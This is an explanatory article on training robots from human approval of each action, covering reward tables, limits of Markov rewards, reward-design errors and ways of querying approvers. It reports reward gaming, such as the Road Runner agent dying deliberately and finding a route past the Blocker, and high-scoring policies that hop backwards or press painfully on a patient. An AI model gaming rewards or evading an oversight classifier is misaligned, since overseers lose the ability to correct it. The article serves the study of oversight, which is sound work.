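# Training a robot by human approval of each action: reward tables and the difficulty of getting reliable approvals

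## Working out whether a person can fill the table by hand

A designer can train a robot's controller, the program that chooses its actions, by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries things out and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The most literal way to specify the reward is a reward table, which lists one number for every action in every state. A state is everything about the situation that the controller takes into account when it chooses an action. An action is one choice open to it at one decision, from a motor command to an instruction such as "go to the kitchen".

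A person can supply the numbers by judging how good it is to take each action in each state, all consequences considered. Such a judgement is an approval, and the person who gives it is the approver. The approver may or may not be the user, the person whose preferences the robot should serve.

Whether one person can fill a whole table this way depends first on its size. The number of states times the number of actions gives the number of entries, and each entry costs the approver a few seconds of thought:

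hours of work = states × actions × seconds per judgement ÷ 3,600

Imagine a robot that carries drinks on a tray to guests in a small flat. This tray robot has 160 states and 4 actions, so its table has 640 entries. An approver who spends 5 seconds on each entry finishes in about 53 minutes. The 5 seconds is an assumption, and it is optimistic if the approver must first picture the situation from a written description.

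Filling the table by hand becomes difficult when the state has to include more of the flat. Suppose the right action also depends on ten yes/no facts, such as whether the kitchen door is open, whether the floor is wet and whether somebody is asleep. Each fact doubles the number of states, and a movable object, such as an umbrella stand, multiplies it by 20 if it can be in any of 20 cells.

| What the state includes | Entries | Time at 5 seconds each |
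|---|---|---|
| The original 160 states | 640 | 53 minutes |
| The same, with five yes/no facts | 20,480 | 28 hours |
| The same, with ten yes/no facts | 655,360 | 910 hours |
| The original states, with ten objects, each in any of 20 cells | about 6.6 × 10^15 | about a billion years |

At 40 hours a week, 910 hours is about 23 weeks of work. Working faster barely helps, because it only divides the total by a constant, and each new fact multiplies it. At one second per judgement, the last row still takes about 200 million years. Removing impossible states doesn't help much either. If no two objects can share a cell, the last row falls to roughly 68 million years at the original 5 seconds per judgement.

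Van Roy (2025), in the university lecture notes *Reward Learning*, does the same count in symbols, with one adjustable number for each pair of state and action. He uses the table as a teaching example, practical only while the computer can store and update it. The largest table a person can fill by hand is much smaller than the largest a computer can handle. A laptop can store 655,360 numbers in about five megabytes.

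Nobody would work through the last row entry by entry. A sensible person would settle a vast number of entries at once by saying that the umbrella stand doesn't affect whether the robot should enter the kitchen. But that is a rule about features of the situation, and a program that applies it is already acting as an approval model, a function that predicts approval for actions nobody has judged.

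### Fast decisions and continuous sensors

The count so far assumes the approver fills in the table at a desk. If the approver instead judges the robot's actions as it moves, how often the robot chooses an action also matters. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, or about 109,000 actions an hour. At 5 seconds per action, an approver would need about 150 hours to judge one hour of driving.

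People also react late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay between an event and a person's feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which the TurtleBot makes 6 to 24 more decisions. Their trainer nevertheless taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The robot makes about 3,600 decisions in two minutes, far more than anyone could judge one by one. The training worked because the robot computed its action preferences as linear functions of image features instead of storing them in a table, so one press on a game controller changed its behaviour across many similar images. Coarser actions also reduce the number of judgements, since "go to the kitchen" needs one where motor commands need thousands.

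Continuous sensors raise a more basic difficulty, because a table needs a finite list of states and a distance in metres can take infinitely many values. Even a heavily simplified camera image has too many possible states. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced each picture to two colour channels, one for the ball and one for a cylinder, and summed each channel over an 8 × 8 grid, which left 128 numbers. If a designer rounded each number to "colour present" or "colour absent", there would be 2^128 possible patterns, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Most would never occur, but nobody could list in advance the ones that would.

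The usual remedy is to divide each quantity into intervals. With k quantities and b intervals for each, there are b^k states. Six quantities with ten intervals each give a million states, and halving the width of the intervals multiplies that by 64. The designer therefore has a strong reason to use wide intervals, but these hide distinctions that the approver needs. Suppose an interval covers half a metre, with a table at its far edge. A robot 45 centimetres from the table may safely move forward, while a robot 5 centimetres away will hit it. Both are in the same state, so the approver can enter only one number for "forward", and the robot will either hit tables or stop well short of them.

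Coarse cells also leave the robot's position within the cell out of the state, even though that position affects where "forward" takes it. Most reward-learning algorithms have guarantees that hold only when the state includes everything relevant to what happens next.

### What a complete table cannot express

Suppose the approver finishes all the same. Some tasks still lie beyond the table, because each entry depends on the present state and action and never on how the robot got there. The technical name for such a reward function is Markov. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks it can convey. A policy is the rule by which the controller picks an action in each state, and Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment and policies that always choose the same action in the same state. They compare policies by expected return from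 the starting state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's. They define a task in one of three ways:

- A set of acceptable policies. The table succeeds if all of these tie for the highest return and every other policy falls strictly below them. Under a looser standard the acceptable policies may differ in return, provided that each beats every unacceptable one.
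- An ordering of policies. The designer might name some excellent policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. With this a designer can ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no reward table. Their smallest example has two states and two actions. In the tray robot's version, the robot visits one guest and then another, and serves each of them tea or coffee. The user wants one guest to get tea and the other coffee, but does not care which guest gets which.

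Write x(tea) and x(coffee) for the table's entries at the first guest, y(tea) and y(coffee) for those at the second, and γ for the discount factor. The two acceptable plans have these returns:

- tea, then coffee: x(tea) + γ·y(coffee)
- coffee, then tea: x(coffee) + γ·y(tea)

The two unacceptable plans have these:

- tea twice: x(tea) + γ·y(tea)
- coffee twice: x(coffee) + γ·y(coffee)

The values of the two acceptable plans add up to x(tea) + x(coffee) + γ·(y(tea) + y(coffee)), and so do the values of the two unacceptable plans. If each acceptable plan beat each unacceptable one, the acceptable plans would have the larger sum, so no choice of numbers works. Abel and colleagues show that no reward table works for their version of the example, whatever the discount factor and however actions lead from one state to another.

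Myopic training, where the robot takes the action with the highest approval in each state, has the same problem. To allow both acceptable plans, the person must give tea and coffee equal approval for each guest, but then the robot can serve tea twice. The instruction "Keep moving in one direction, whichever you like" fails on a grid for the same reason.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. If the user will accept tea for the first guest and coffee for the second, the table is easy to fill in, with 1 for the chosen drink at each guest and 0 for the other. The same method produces any single policy of fixed choices. Wang, Trimbach and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching a Robot Tasks of Arbitrary Complexity via Human Feedback*, note that a Markov reward function can specify at most m^n distinct behaviours with n states and m actions. For the tray robot that limit is 4^160, or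 about 2 × 10^96, but none of these behaviours can depend on what happened earlier. If the first guest picks the drink and the second should get the other one, no fixed choice at the second guest will work.

Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a table exists. For a set of acceptable policies it runs as follows.

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies times the matching table entries, so it is linear in the unknown entries.
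2. Do the same for the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
3. Give a linear-programming solver two demands: all acceptable policies have equal return, and every fringe policy falls below them by at least some margin ε. The solver then makes ε as large as it can.
4. If ε comes out above zero, the solver's numbers are a working table. If not, no table exists.

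Checking the fringe is enough because any bad policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and that path must cross the fringe to enter the acceptable set. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

To use this on a robot, the designer has to know how the environment responds to each action and list the acceptable policies. The table's entries must also be free to take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that allows only the rewards 0 and 1 is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. An approver who can only answer yes or no is therefore in a worse position than one who can give any number. A table that works in one environment may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues construct two environments with the same states and actions, and a task that rewards on states can express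 in each separately, but no single set of such rewards works in both.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, mostly in environments with four states and three actions and at γ = 0.95. In nearly every setting, no reward table could express some of the sets, so the problem is not limited to contrived puzzles. Clearly more tasks were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random sets differ from the tasks people give robots, and the researchers warn that the trends may be particular to their environments.

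They also tried a computed table on a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a floor so slippery that 35% of moves go sideways. The task allowed two very cautious policies, which never step towards a cell from which a slip could end in the fire. Over 50 runs, a standard learning algorithm quickly reached one of these policies with the computed table. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The usual reward is valid for a task that allows somewhat more risk than the designer intended, but the designer couldn't tell this from the numbers.

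### Adding memory to the state

The limit comes from information the state leaves out, so the fix is to add that information. If the state at the second guest records what the first guest got, the tea-and-coffee problem has three states instead of two and six table entries instead of four, and a reward of 1 for serving the second guest the other drink solves it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise describes the limit as one on rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space as the environment.

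A remembered fact enlarges the table as much as any other fact. Remembering one yes/no fact doubles the tray robot's table to 1,280 entries, which is still manageable. Remembering the last five actions instead multiplies the original 640 entries by 4^5 = 1,024, giving the same 655,360 entries and 910 hours as before. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

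So the designer has to choose what the robot remembers. Wang and colleagues write the task in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "eventually", "always" and "until". Software then turns the formula into an extended set of states that holds only the memory the task requires. For "Visit x, then y", the robot only has to remember whether it has been to x. "Do not visit x unless you have visited y exactly once" requires a counter for visits to y with three values: never, once and more than once. In their experiments, more than half of the participants, none of them experts, successfully trained every task they were given by building up from simpler ones.

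*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several notations and proves that temporal logic can express the one-of-each ordering, which Markov rewards cannot, but that Markov rewards can express other orderings that temporal logic cannot. Logic therefore cannot fully replace reward. Memory also adds a burden that the number of entries does not show, because the approver has to take the remembered events into account in every judgement. For example, a snapshot of the robot at the second guest is no longer enough.

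### How well people set the numbers

Even if a table is small enough to fill by hand and can express the task, the person may still put in the wrong numbers. The best direct evidence comes from Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour each to train an agent in a tiny simulated world.

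The world is a grid, 6 × 6 for the first 12 participants and 4 × 4 for the other 18, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had to choose just four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

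More than half of the participants (53%) submitted numbers that did not encode the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the best policy for each submission and comparing its score with the true optimal score. 83% of the submissions passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. Many participants had therefore produced numbers that worked in the layouts they saw.

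The recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest why. Of the 30 participants, 83% at some point ranked the states by how good each one is to be in and gave the best the highest number. One of them chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. This ranking is defensible, but the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. The optimal policy for these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at every step without risking negative rewards on the walk back from the food. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards accumulate.

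Van Roy's notes give an example in which a small amount of this confusion ruins the policy. An agent can wait in an ordinary state for a reward of 0, pass through a stepping stone for a reward of −1, and reach a goal for a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the ordinary state and usually stays there a long time. Suppose the designer credits the stepping stone with M/20 because it leads to the goal. If M is large enough and the wait long enough, the best policy under the altered rewards is to stay on the stepping stone forever, which earns a true average reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. An approval takes all consequences into account, so it is the kind of number that causes this failure when an algorithm adds it up over time as though it were reward.

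Numbers that work well in one learning set-up may also work poorly in another. Booth and colleagues ran 5,196 versions of the four numbers through the same learning algorithm at discount factors (γ) of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and ranked them by how well the agent did. The rankings at different discount factors were almost unrelated (rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical order). Of the 22 human participants who tried several sets of numbers and ended with one that was sound at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a set that did markedly better with some standard algorithm. All this evidence comes from one toy world and a one-hour session. Professionals with weeks to spare might do better, but real tasks are harder and seldom come with a known right answer to check against.

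Published work on self-driving cars suggests that even people with time and expertise have trouble setting rewards by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the reward functions in 19 papers and examines 10 of them closely, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave a higher total reward to a drive that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

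A second comparison puts a number on the tolerance for risk. Find the success rate p at which driving and staying parked come out equal:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

If a successful trip is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −90, then p is 0.9, or nine successes for every crash. On a 10-kilometre route, that is about 95 kilometres per collision, counting the half-trip that ends in the crash. Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for all nine reward functions and compared the results with accident statistics. Even the strictest function would allow 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine papers dealt with a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.

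Knox and colleagues turned their findings into eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

1. Does it reward a way of doing the task, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, where it should reward the outcome? (13 of the 19 papers did.)
2. Does it rank two trajectories differently from how everybody would rank them?
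3. Does it accept more risk than people accept?
4. Does the trained policy misbehave in a way that the numbers encourage, such as driving in circles to collect reward for progress?
5. Does it omit something that matters, such as the comfort of passengers?
6. Does it count the same outcome twice?
7. Did the designers adjust the numbers until the trained behaviour looked right?
8. Does the written description leave out the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode?

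On the seventh check, all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. The second check takes the least work for a hand-filled table, because it needs only two trajectories whose ranking is beyond dispute and a few additions.

Later work has tried to make such checks systematic. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) introduced a method that searches for environments likely to expose a flaw in the current reward numbers. In tests with a simulated designer, the method led to better rewards than using random or deliberately difficult environments. One useful test case was a nearly empty road, on which the car crashed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between trajectories, and warns that the score is misleading if the person's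 stated preferences differ from their real ones.

Since then, language models have taken over much of the work of setting the numbers. The model writes a reward function as code, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that rewards made this way typically far surpass human-written ones. It compares six such methods on simulated robots and isolates 30 design choices, of which four clearly help. On the harder tasks, scores were a poor guide to behaviour. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot scored about as well. Only two people, both co-authors of the paper, did the rating, but a small panel is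 enough to tell hopping backwards from walking. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Using a language model saves people the work of setting the numbers, but someone still has to check that those numbers describe the right task.

### A rule for when to fill the table by hand

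The approver's available hours limit how large a table they can fill. They need to make two passes, because a single pass cannot show whether they would give the same answer again. At 5 seconds per judgement, a 40-hour week covers 14,400 entries, or 3,600 states with four actions each. The tray robot's table fits within that limit with up to four extra yes/no facts (10,240 entries), but not with five.

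The next step is to take a few dozen states at random, describe each to the approver exactly as the table records it, and ask about each action. If the approver ever answers "that depends", the state is missing a fact about the present or the past, which should be added before counting the entries again. A hand-filled table is workable if the approver can still judge every entry once those answers have stopped, and if the policy computed from the finished table passes the comparisons whose outcome nobody disputes. If there are now too many entries, the approver can judge only a sample, and the choice of sample matters a great deal.

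## Choosing which actions to put to the person, when, and on what scale

When a reward table is too large to fill by hand, the designer has to decide which actions to show the approver, how much behaviour each judgement covers, whether the approver judges before or after the robot acts, and what form the answer takes. These decisions determine how much work the approver has and what they are likely to miss.

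### How large an action to judge

An action can be a single motor command, a short movement or a whole sub-task, and one robot can work at all three levels. The arm in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) receives 12.5 motor commands a second. Its control model plans 25 commands at a time but replans after the arm has carried out ten, so it starts a new short movement every 0.8 seconds. The person chooses only the sub-tasks, such as opening a drawer, placing a spoon inside and closing the drawer.

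At 5 seconds per judgement, an approver would need 62.5 hours to judge an hour of this arm's motor commands, and just over six hours to judge the short movements it makes in that hour. If each sub-task lasts 20 seconds, the hour contains 180 of them, which would take 15 minutes to judge.

Motor commands are also hard to judge well. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a proposal on the website Arbital for training systems on a person's approval of their actions, notes that it is much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build a system that can explain why a particular motor action suits a particular situation. Hardly anybody could say whether the tray robot's left wheel should turn two degrees further. Small actions do have the advantage that little can go wrong within one of them.

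People find short movements easier to think about. In *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), people guided a robot arm by marking a point on the camera picture, drawing a trace or giving a rough direction. They gave two to five inputs per run on average, and the arm followed at least 97% of them. These inputs were instructions, not approvals, but an approver would have to picture the same kind of movement. For the tray robot, a step into the next cell is a good short movement because the approver can see where it ends.

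A person can judge a sub-task quickly. The system in *Action-Sketcher* (2026) draws a box and an arrow on the camera picture before each sub-task, and reviewing the sketch takes only 3 to 5 seconds. But a sub-task can leave out important details, so someone who approves "go to the kitchen" may not know that the robot will cross the wet floor. The designer can put the detail into the action ("go to the kitchen through the hall") or show the planned route. A fixed safety controller can handle some of the details that the approver still doesn't see. The brain-controlled arm has one that keeps it from getting too close to the user, whichever sub-task the user picks.

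The size of the action also affects which form of answer works. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies a learner that receives one verdict on each of m equal segments of an H-step run. If the verdict is the total reward in the segment, cutting the run more finely hardly speeds up learning. If the verdict is only yes or no, the reward that the learner forgoes while learning depends on this factor, where r_max is the largest reward for one step:

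exp(H × r_max ÷ 2m)

For a 20-step run with r_max = 1, the factor is about 22,000 with one verdict for the whole run and about 2.7 with ten verdicts. The total reward of a long segment can be so clearly good or bad that the answer is almost certain in advance, in which case the answer reveals little about the individual steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same exponential growth for a learner that generalises between states. In both papers the verdict depends only on rewards within the segment, whereas a person giving approval also considers later consequences. Still, the results are a reason to avoid asking for only a yes or no on a long sub-task.

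### Asking before or after the action runs

If the person judges each action before the robot takes it, they can prevent bad actions, and the robot can't use an action to influence the verdict on it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest version, in which the robot sends a description of the action it proposes and waits for the person to score it before acting. The paper calls this impractical. If each score took 5 seconds, the tray robot would spend two and a half minutes of a 30-step trip waiting.

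A preview reduces the waiting, because the person steps in only when something looks wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the planned path of the robot's hand as coloured spheres over the scene. The operator holds a trigger to take over before a bad movement begins, and releases it to return control. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a team in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a robot competition. The team inspected a preview of each motion while their robot climbed out of a car, because a fall would have lost them the contest. But when people can object without having to approve, the designer has to interpret their silence, which may mean that they liked the movement or that they were looking elsewhere.

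Judging an action afterwards lets the approver see what it did, replay it slowly and share the recording with other people. But it comes too late to prevent harm from that action, and if the approver responds live, someone has to work out which action the response refers to. Seeing the outcome can also mislead the approver. If a robot can hurry across a wet floor safely nine times out of ten, an approver who watches one success may approve a bad habit. Judging afterwards therefore suits actions that have consistent results and do little harm when they fail.

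### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, ran an early test of judging before execution. A person watched a program learn an Atari video game, slowed down so that the person could keep up. Whenever the program was about to cause an outcome that the researchers had declared catastrophic, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty. The forbidden outcomes were these:

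- Pong: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen
- Space Invaders: shooting the player's own defensive barriers
- Road Runner: losing a life on the first level

After 4.5 hours the person stopped, and the Blocker, a classifier that had learned to imitate the person's decisions, took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

With oversight, the programs learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well and caused no catastrophes, compared with more than ten thousand in each game without it. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but didn't eliminate them.

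An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level, where the program scored more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data presumably contained too few frames like that for it to classify the move as dangerous. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. This suggests that rechecking a few labels can help more than collecting new ones.

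Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong, the program never stopped causing catastrophes, apparently because further learning kept overwriting what it had learned about the danger. Even after a program had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden move varied between about one in a billion and three in ten.

The researchers estimated the human work with a short formula:

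time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the person's watching time was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If catastrophes had been that rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a program may need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, the estimated watching time is at least a year.

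Suppose one in 200 of the tray robot's proposed steps would spill the tea, each judgement takes 5 seconds, and the classifier needs 120 examples of spills. The approver would have to work for about 33 hours. If the robot is already good and only one proposal in 10,000 would cause a spill, collecting the same number of examples would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. The designer should therefore collect examples of danger early, or stage them. In the experiments, every catastrophe could be avoided at the last moment, as a step onto a wet floor can be, but a spill caused by loading the tray with too many cups cannot.

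Later methods, several of which *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, use the person's interventions more fully. HG-DAgger lets a supervisor decide when to take over and learns from the corrections, while ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on how novel and risky the situation is. RLIF treats the moment of takeover as a negative reward, so the correction need not be very good. HIL-SERL stores corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. In general, these methods still leave monitoring and timing to the operator. *UniIntervene++* gives both jobs to a second learned agent and keeps human takeover as a backup. This agent keeps learning along with the robot, whereas the Blocker stopped learning once the person left.

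### Judging behaviour that never happens

Imagined behaviour can be as safe as a judgement in advance, and the robot doesn't have to wait. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which works as follows:

1. A model learns from recordings of random behaviour how the environment responds to actions.
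2. The method uses this model to invent runs that would be informative to label.
3. The person labels each step of a run as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied.

The method looks for four kinds of run: ones the networks disagree on, ones they predict to be very good, ones they predict to be very bad, and ones unlike anything the person has labelled. Seeing a run with a high predicted reward lets the person catch a mistake in the prediction before a robot exploits it. In such a run, the tray robot might race to a guest with the tray tilted, if speed had earned too many good labels.

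Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In a simple navigation task, the networks learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent visiting any during label collection, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Agents that could gather examples only by moving around failed 75% of the time. The researchers had deliberately placed the training start far from the trap, which favoured the method. In navigation, it was essential to allow unrealistic invented runs, but in a car-racing game the method did best with runs that were possible under the model. Unrealistic pictures can also be hard for a person to label.

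Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, then tested the idea with real people in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collects apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world safely to provide data for a model of how it works. Contractors spent only another 10 hours judging clips generated by the model, drawing 700 reward curves. Each clip was 50 frames long, less than a second of play, so they judged about ten minutes of behaviour in total. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were the contractors' own mistakes. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. People spent most of their time building the model, which can be reused for later tasks in the same world.

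The newest systems generate video of what the robot would do. *World-Gymnast* (2026) replaces the person with GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, to score each video 0 or 1. Whether a person or a model judges, the video must end in the same success or failure as the real action would. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, calls this outcome preservation and notes that without it, a policy looks better than it is.

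An imagined video can show a robot succeeding when the actions paired with it would fail. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a model generated videos along with actions meant to match them. The videos showed the task completed 18% of the time early in training and 50% later, but when a world model simulated the actions, only 6 to 13% of the runs showed success. A person watching the videos would have approved actions that don't do what the video shows. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a world model ranked actions reliably only five to ten steps ahead, on tasks that take 16 to 53 steps. Imagined clips for the tray robot should therefore cover a few steps at a time, and the designer should compare some of them with real runs.

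### Approve, score or choose

Suppose the tray robot is at the kitchen door and has four possible moves. If the approver only approves or rejects each move, the robot learns which moves are acceptable but not which is best. A score from 1 to 10 can convey both. If the approver instead picks the best of the four, the robot doesn't learn whether that move is acceptable, unless "none of these" is an allowed answer. The approver can also name a better action. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that people find giving such advice less frustrating, because its effect on the robot is immediate.

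An answer can carry at most 1 bit with approve or reject, 2 bits with a choice among four actions, and 3.3 bits with a ten-point score. A choice may still be enough, because myopic training needs only the order of the person's preferences to find the best action. Uesato and colleagues define approval by this order alone. If δ(s, a) stands for the approval of action a in state s, it is higher for whichever action the person prefers in that state. A designer who wants the robot to stop whenever no action is acceptable also needs an absolute standard.

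Scores carry more information only if a 7 means the same on Friday as on Monday. Suppose that on Monday the approver is impressed by the new robot and scores everything two points too high, and that by Friday they score everything one point too low. On Monday they give "wait at the door" a 7 instead of a 5, and on Friday they give "go round by the hall" a 6 instead of a 7. The table now ranks waiting above going round, although the approver prefers going round. If the approver scores all four moves for a state in one sitting, the shift affects them equally and doesn't change their order.

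Showing earlier scores also helps. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the screen showed people four runs they had already scored, two with similar predicted returns and two with similar movements. They could revise the old scores or skip a difficult case. About 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button, although only a few people took part.

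People often score unevenly. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to runs with nearly the same return. Return may not capture what people care about, so these differences are not necessarily careless. Five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) chose between pairs of runs, and in some comparisons most of them preferred the run with the lower return because the other looked clumsy. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often a trainer gave advice and how consistent it was, and found that consistency mattered much more. When the advice was inconsistent, giving more of it slightly lowered the reward.

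Asking people only to approve or reject avoids a drifting scale, but they may still approve too readily. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) tested TAMER, a method that predicts the person's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. When two thirds of the feedback was positive, the simulated robot did poorly and could get stuck repeating a circuit of praised moves. People in the study may also have praised a cuter robot more. The tray robot's designer should check the share of approvals early on, because a person who approves nearly everything teaches the robot very little.

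*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes two-way choices on robot tasks as ambiguous and noisy. For example, if an approver picks the route through the hall, the choice doesn't show whether they like it because it is dry or because it is quiet. A possible compromise is a slider that records how strongly the person prefers one option. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), the slider markedly improved learning, though people found a plain choice slightly easier.

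*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced human raters on robot tasks with Gemini, a model that interprets images and text. Gemini rated one run at a time, from "very bad" to "very good". This worked better than earlier methods that asked such models to choose between two runs. When two runs are about equally good, the models tend to report a difference that isn't there. Early in training, however, nearly all the ratings were "bad", so the reward function learned to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues solved this by including every rating level in each training batch and giving rare ratings more weight. The tray robot will need the same correction if the person rejects most of its first steps.

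Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six forms of feedback on ten simulated control tasks: ratings, choices, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. For each form, a program computed 10,000 answers from the true reward. A description gives one score to a whole group of similar state-action pairs, as when a person says that stepping onto any wet floor is bad. The two forms based on descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better on a swimming task. Descriptions are also the form closest to a reward table, because they score states and actions rather than 50-step clips. But people might describe whole groups less accurately than the program did. Neither study shows which form works best with a human approver.

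### All actions, the uncertain ones or the dangerous ones

Asking the person about every action leaves nothing out, but it is realistic only for a table as small as the tray robot's, which has 640 entries. *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) points out that if a domestic robot asks permission every 30 seconds while making dinner, its owner might as well make the dinner without it.

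The simplest way to ask the person for fewer judgments is to review a random sample of actions. In Arbital's proposal, 99% of actions run without review. A second learner sees the remaining 1% and decides whether to challenge each action. Only challenged actions go to the person, who scores both the action and the challenge +1 or −1. The second learner gets 0 for not challenging, so it gains nothing by challenging everything. If the tray robot makes 10,000 decisions and the second learner challenges a fifth of those it sees, the person judges about 20. However, a dangerous action has at least a 99% chance of running, and Arbital admits that even a few failures are too many for some problems.

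The person's answers are most likely to change what the robot learns when the questions are about uncertain actions. To find these, the designer can train several approval models and ask about the actions on which they disagree most, as Reddy and colleagues did with their networks. For the tray robot, these might be moves past a pet that appears in few of the earlier examples. But several models trained on the same examples can agree and still be wrong. Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the person rest while the robot is in familiar situations, but said the program that calls the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. In Road Runner, the early Blocker missed such a case.

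Where mistakes are costly, the designer may prefer to ask about dangerous actions. Spielberg and Azaria propose a number for this, the criticality of an action, which runs from 0 (minimal potential harm) to 1 (extremely high potential harm). The robot asks permission only above a threshold, which the designer sets as follows:

1. Collect actions that cover all levels of criticality evenly.
2. Ask several people whether the robot should request permission for each one, and take the majority answer.
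3. Have the criticality model score every action.
4. Choose the highest threshold that still catches a set share, such as 95%, of the actions for which people want to be asked.

Suppose people want to be asked about 40 of the tray robot's instructions. With a 95% threshold, the robot asks about 38 of them and carries out the other two without asking, and the procedure does not ensure that those two are the least harmful.

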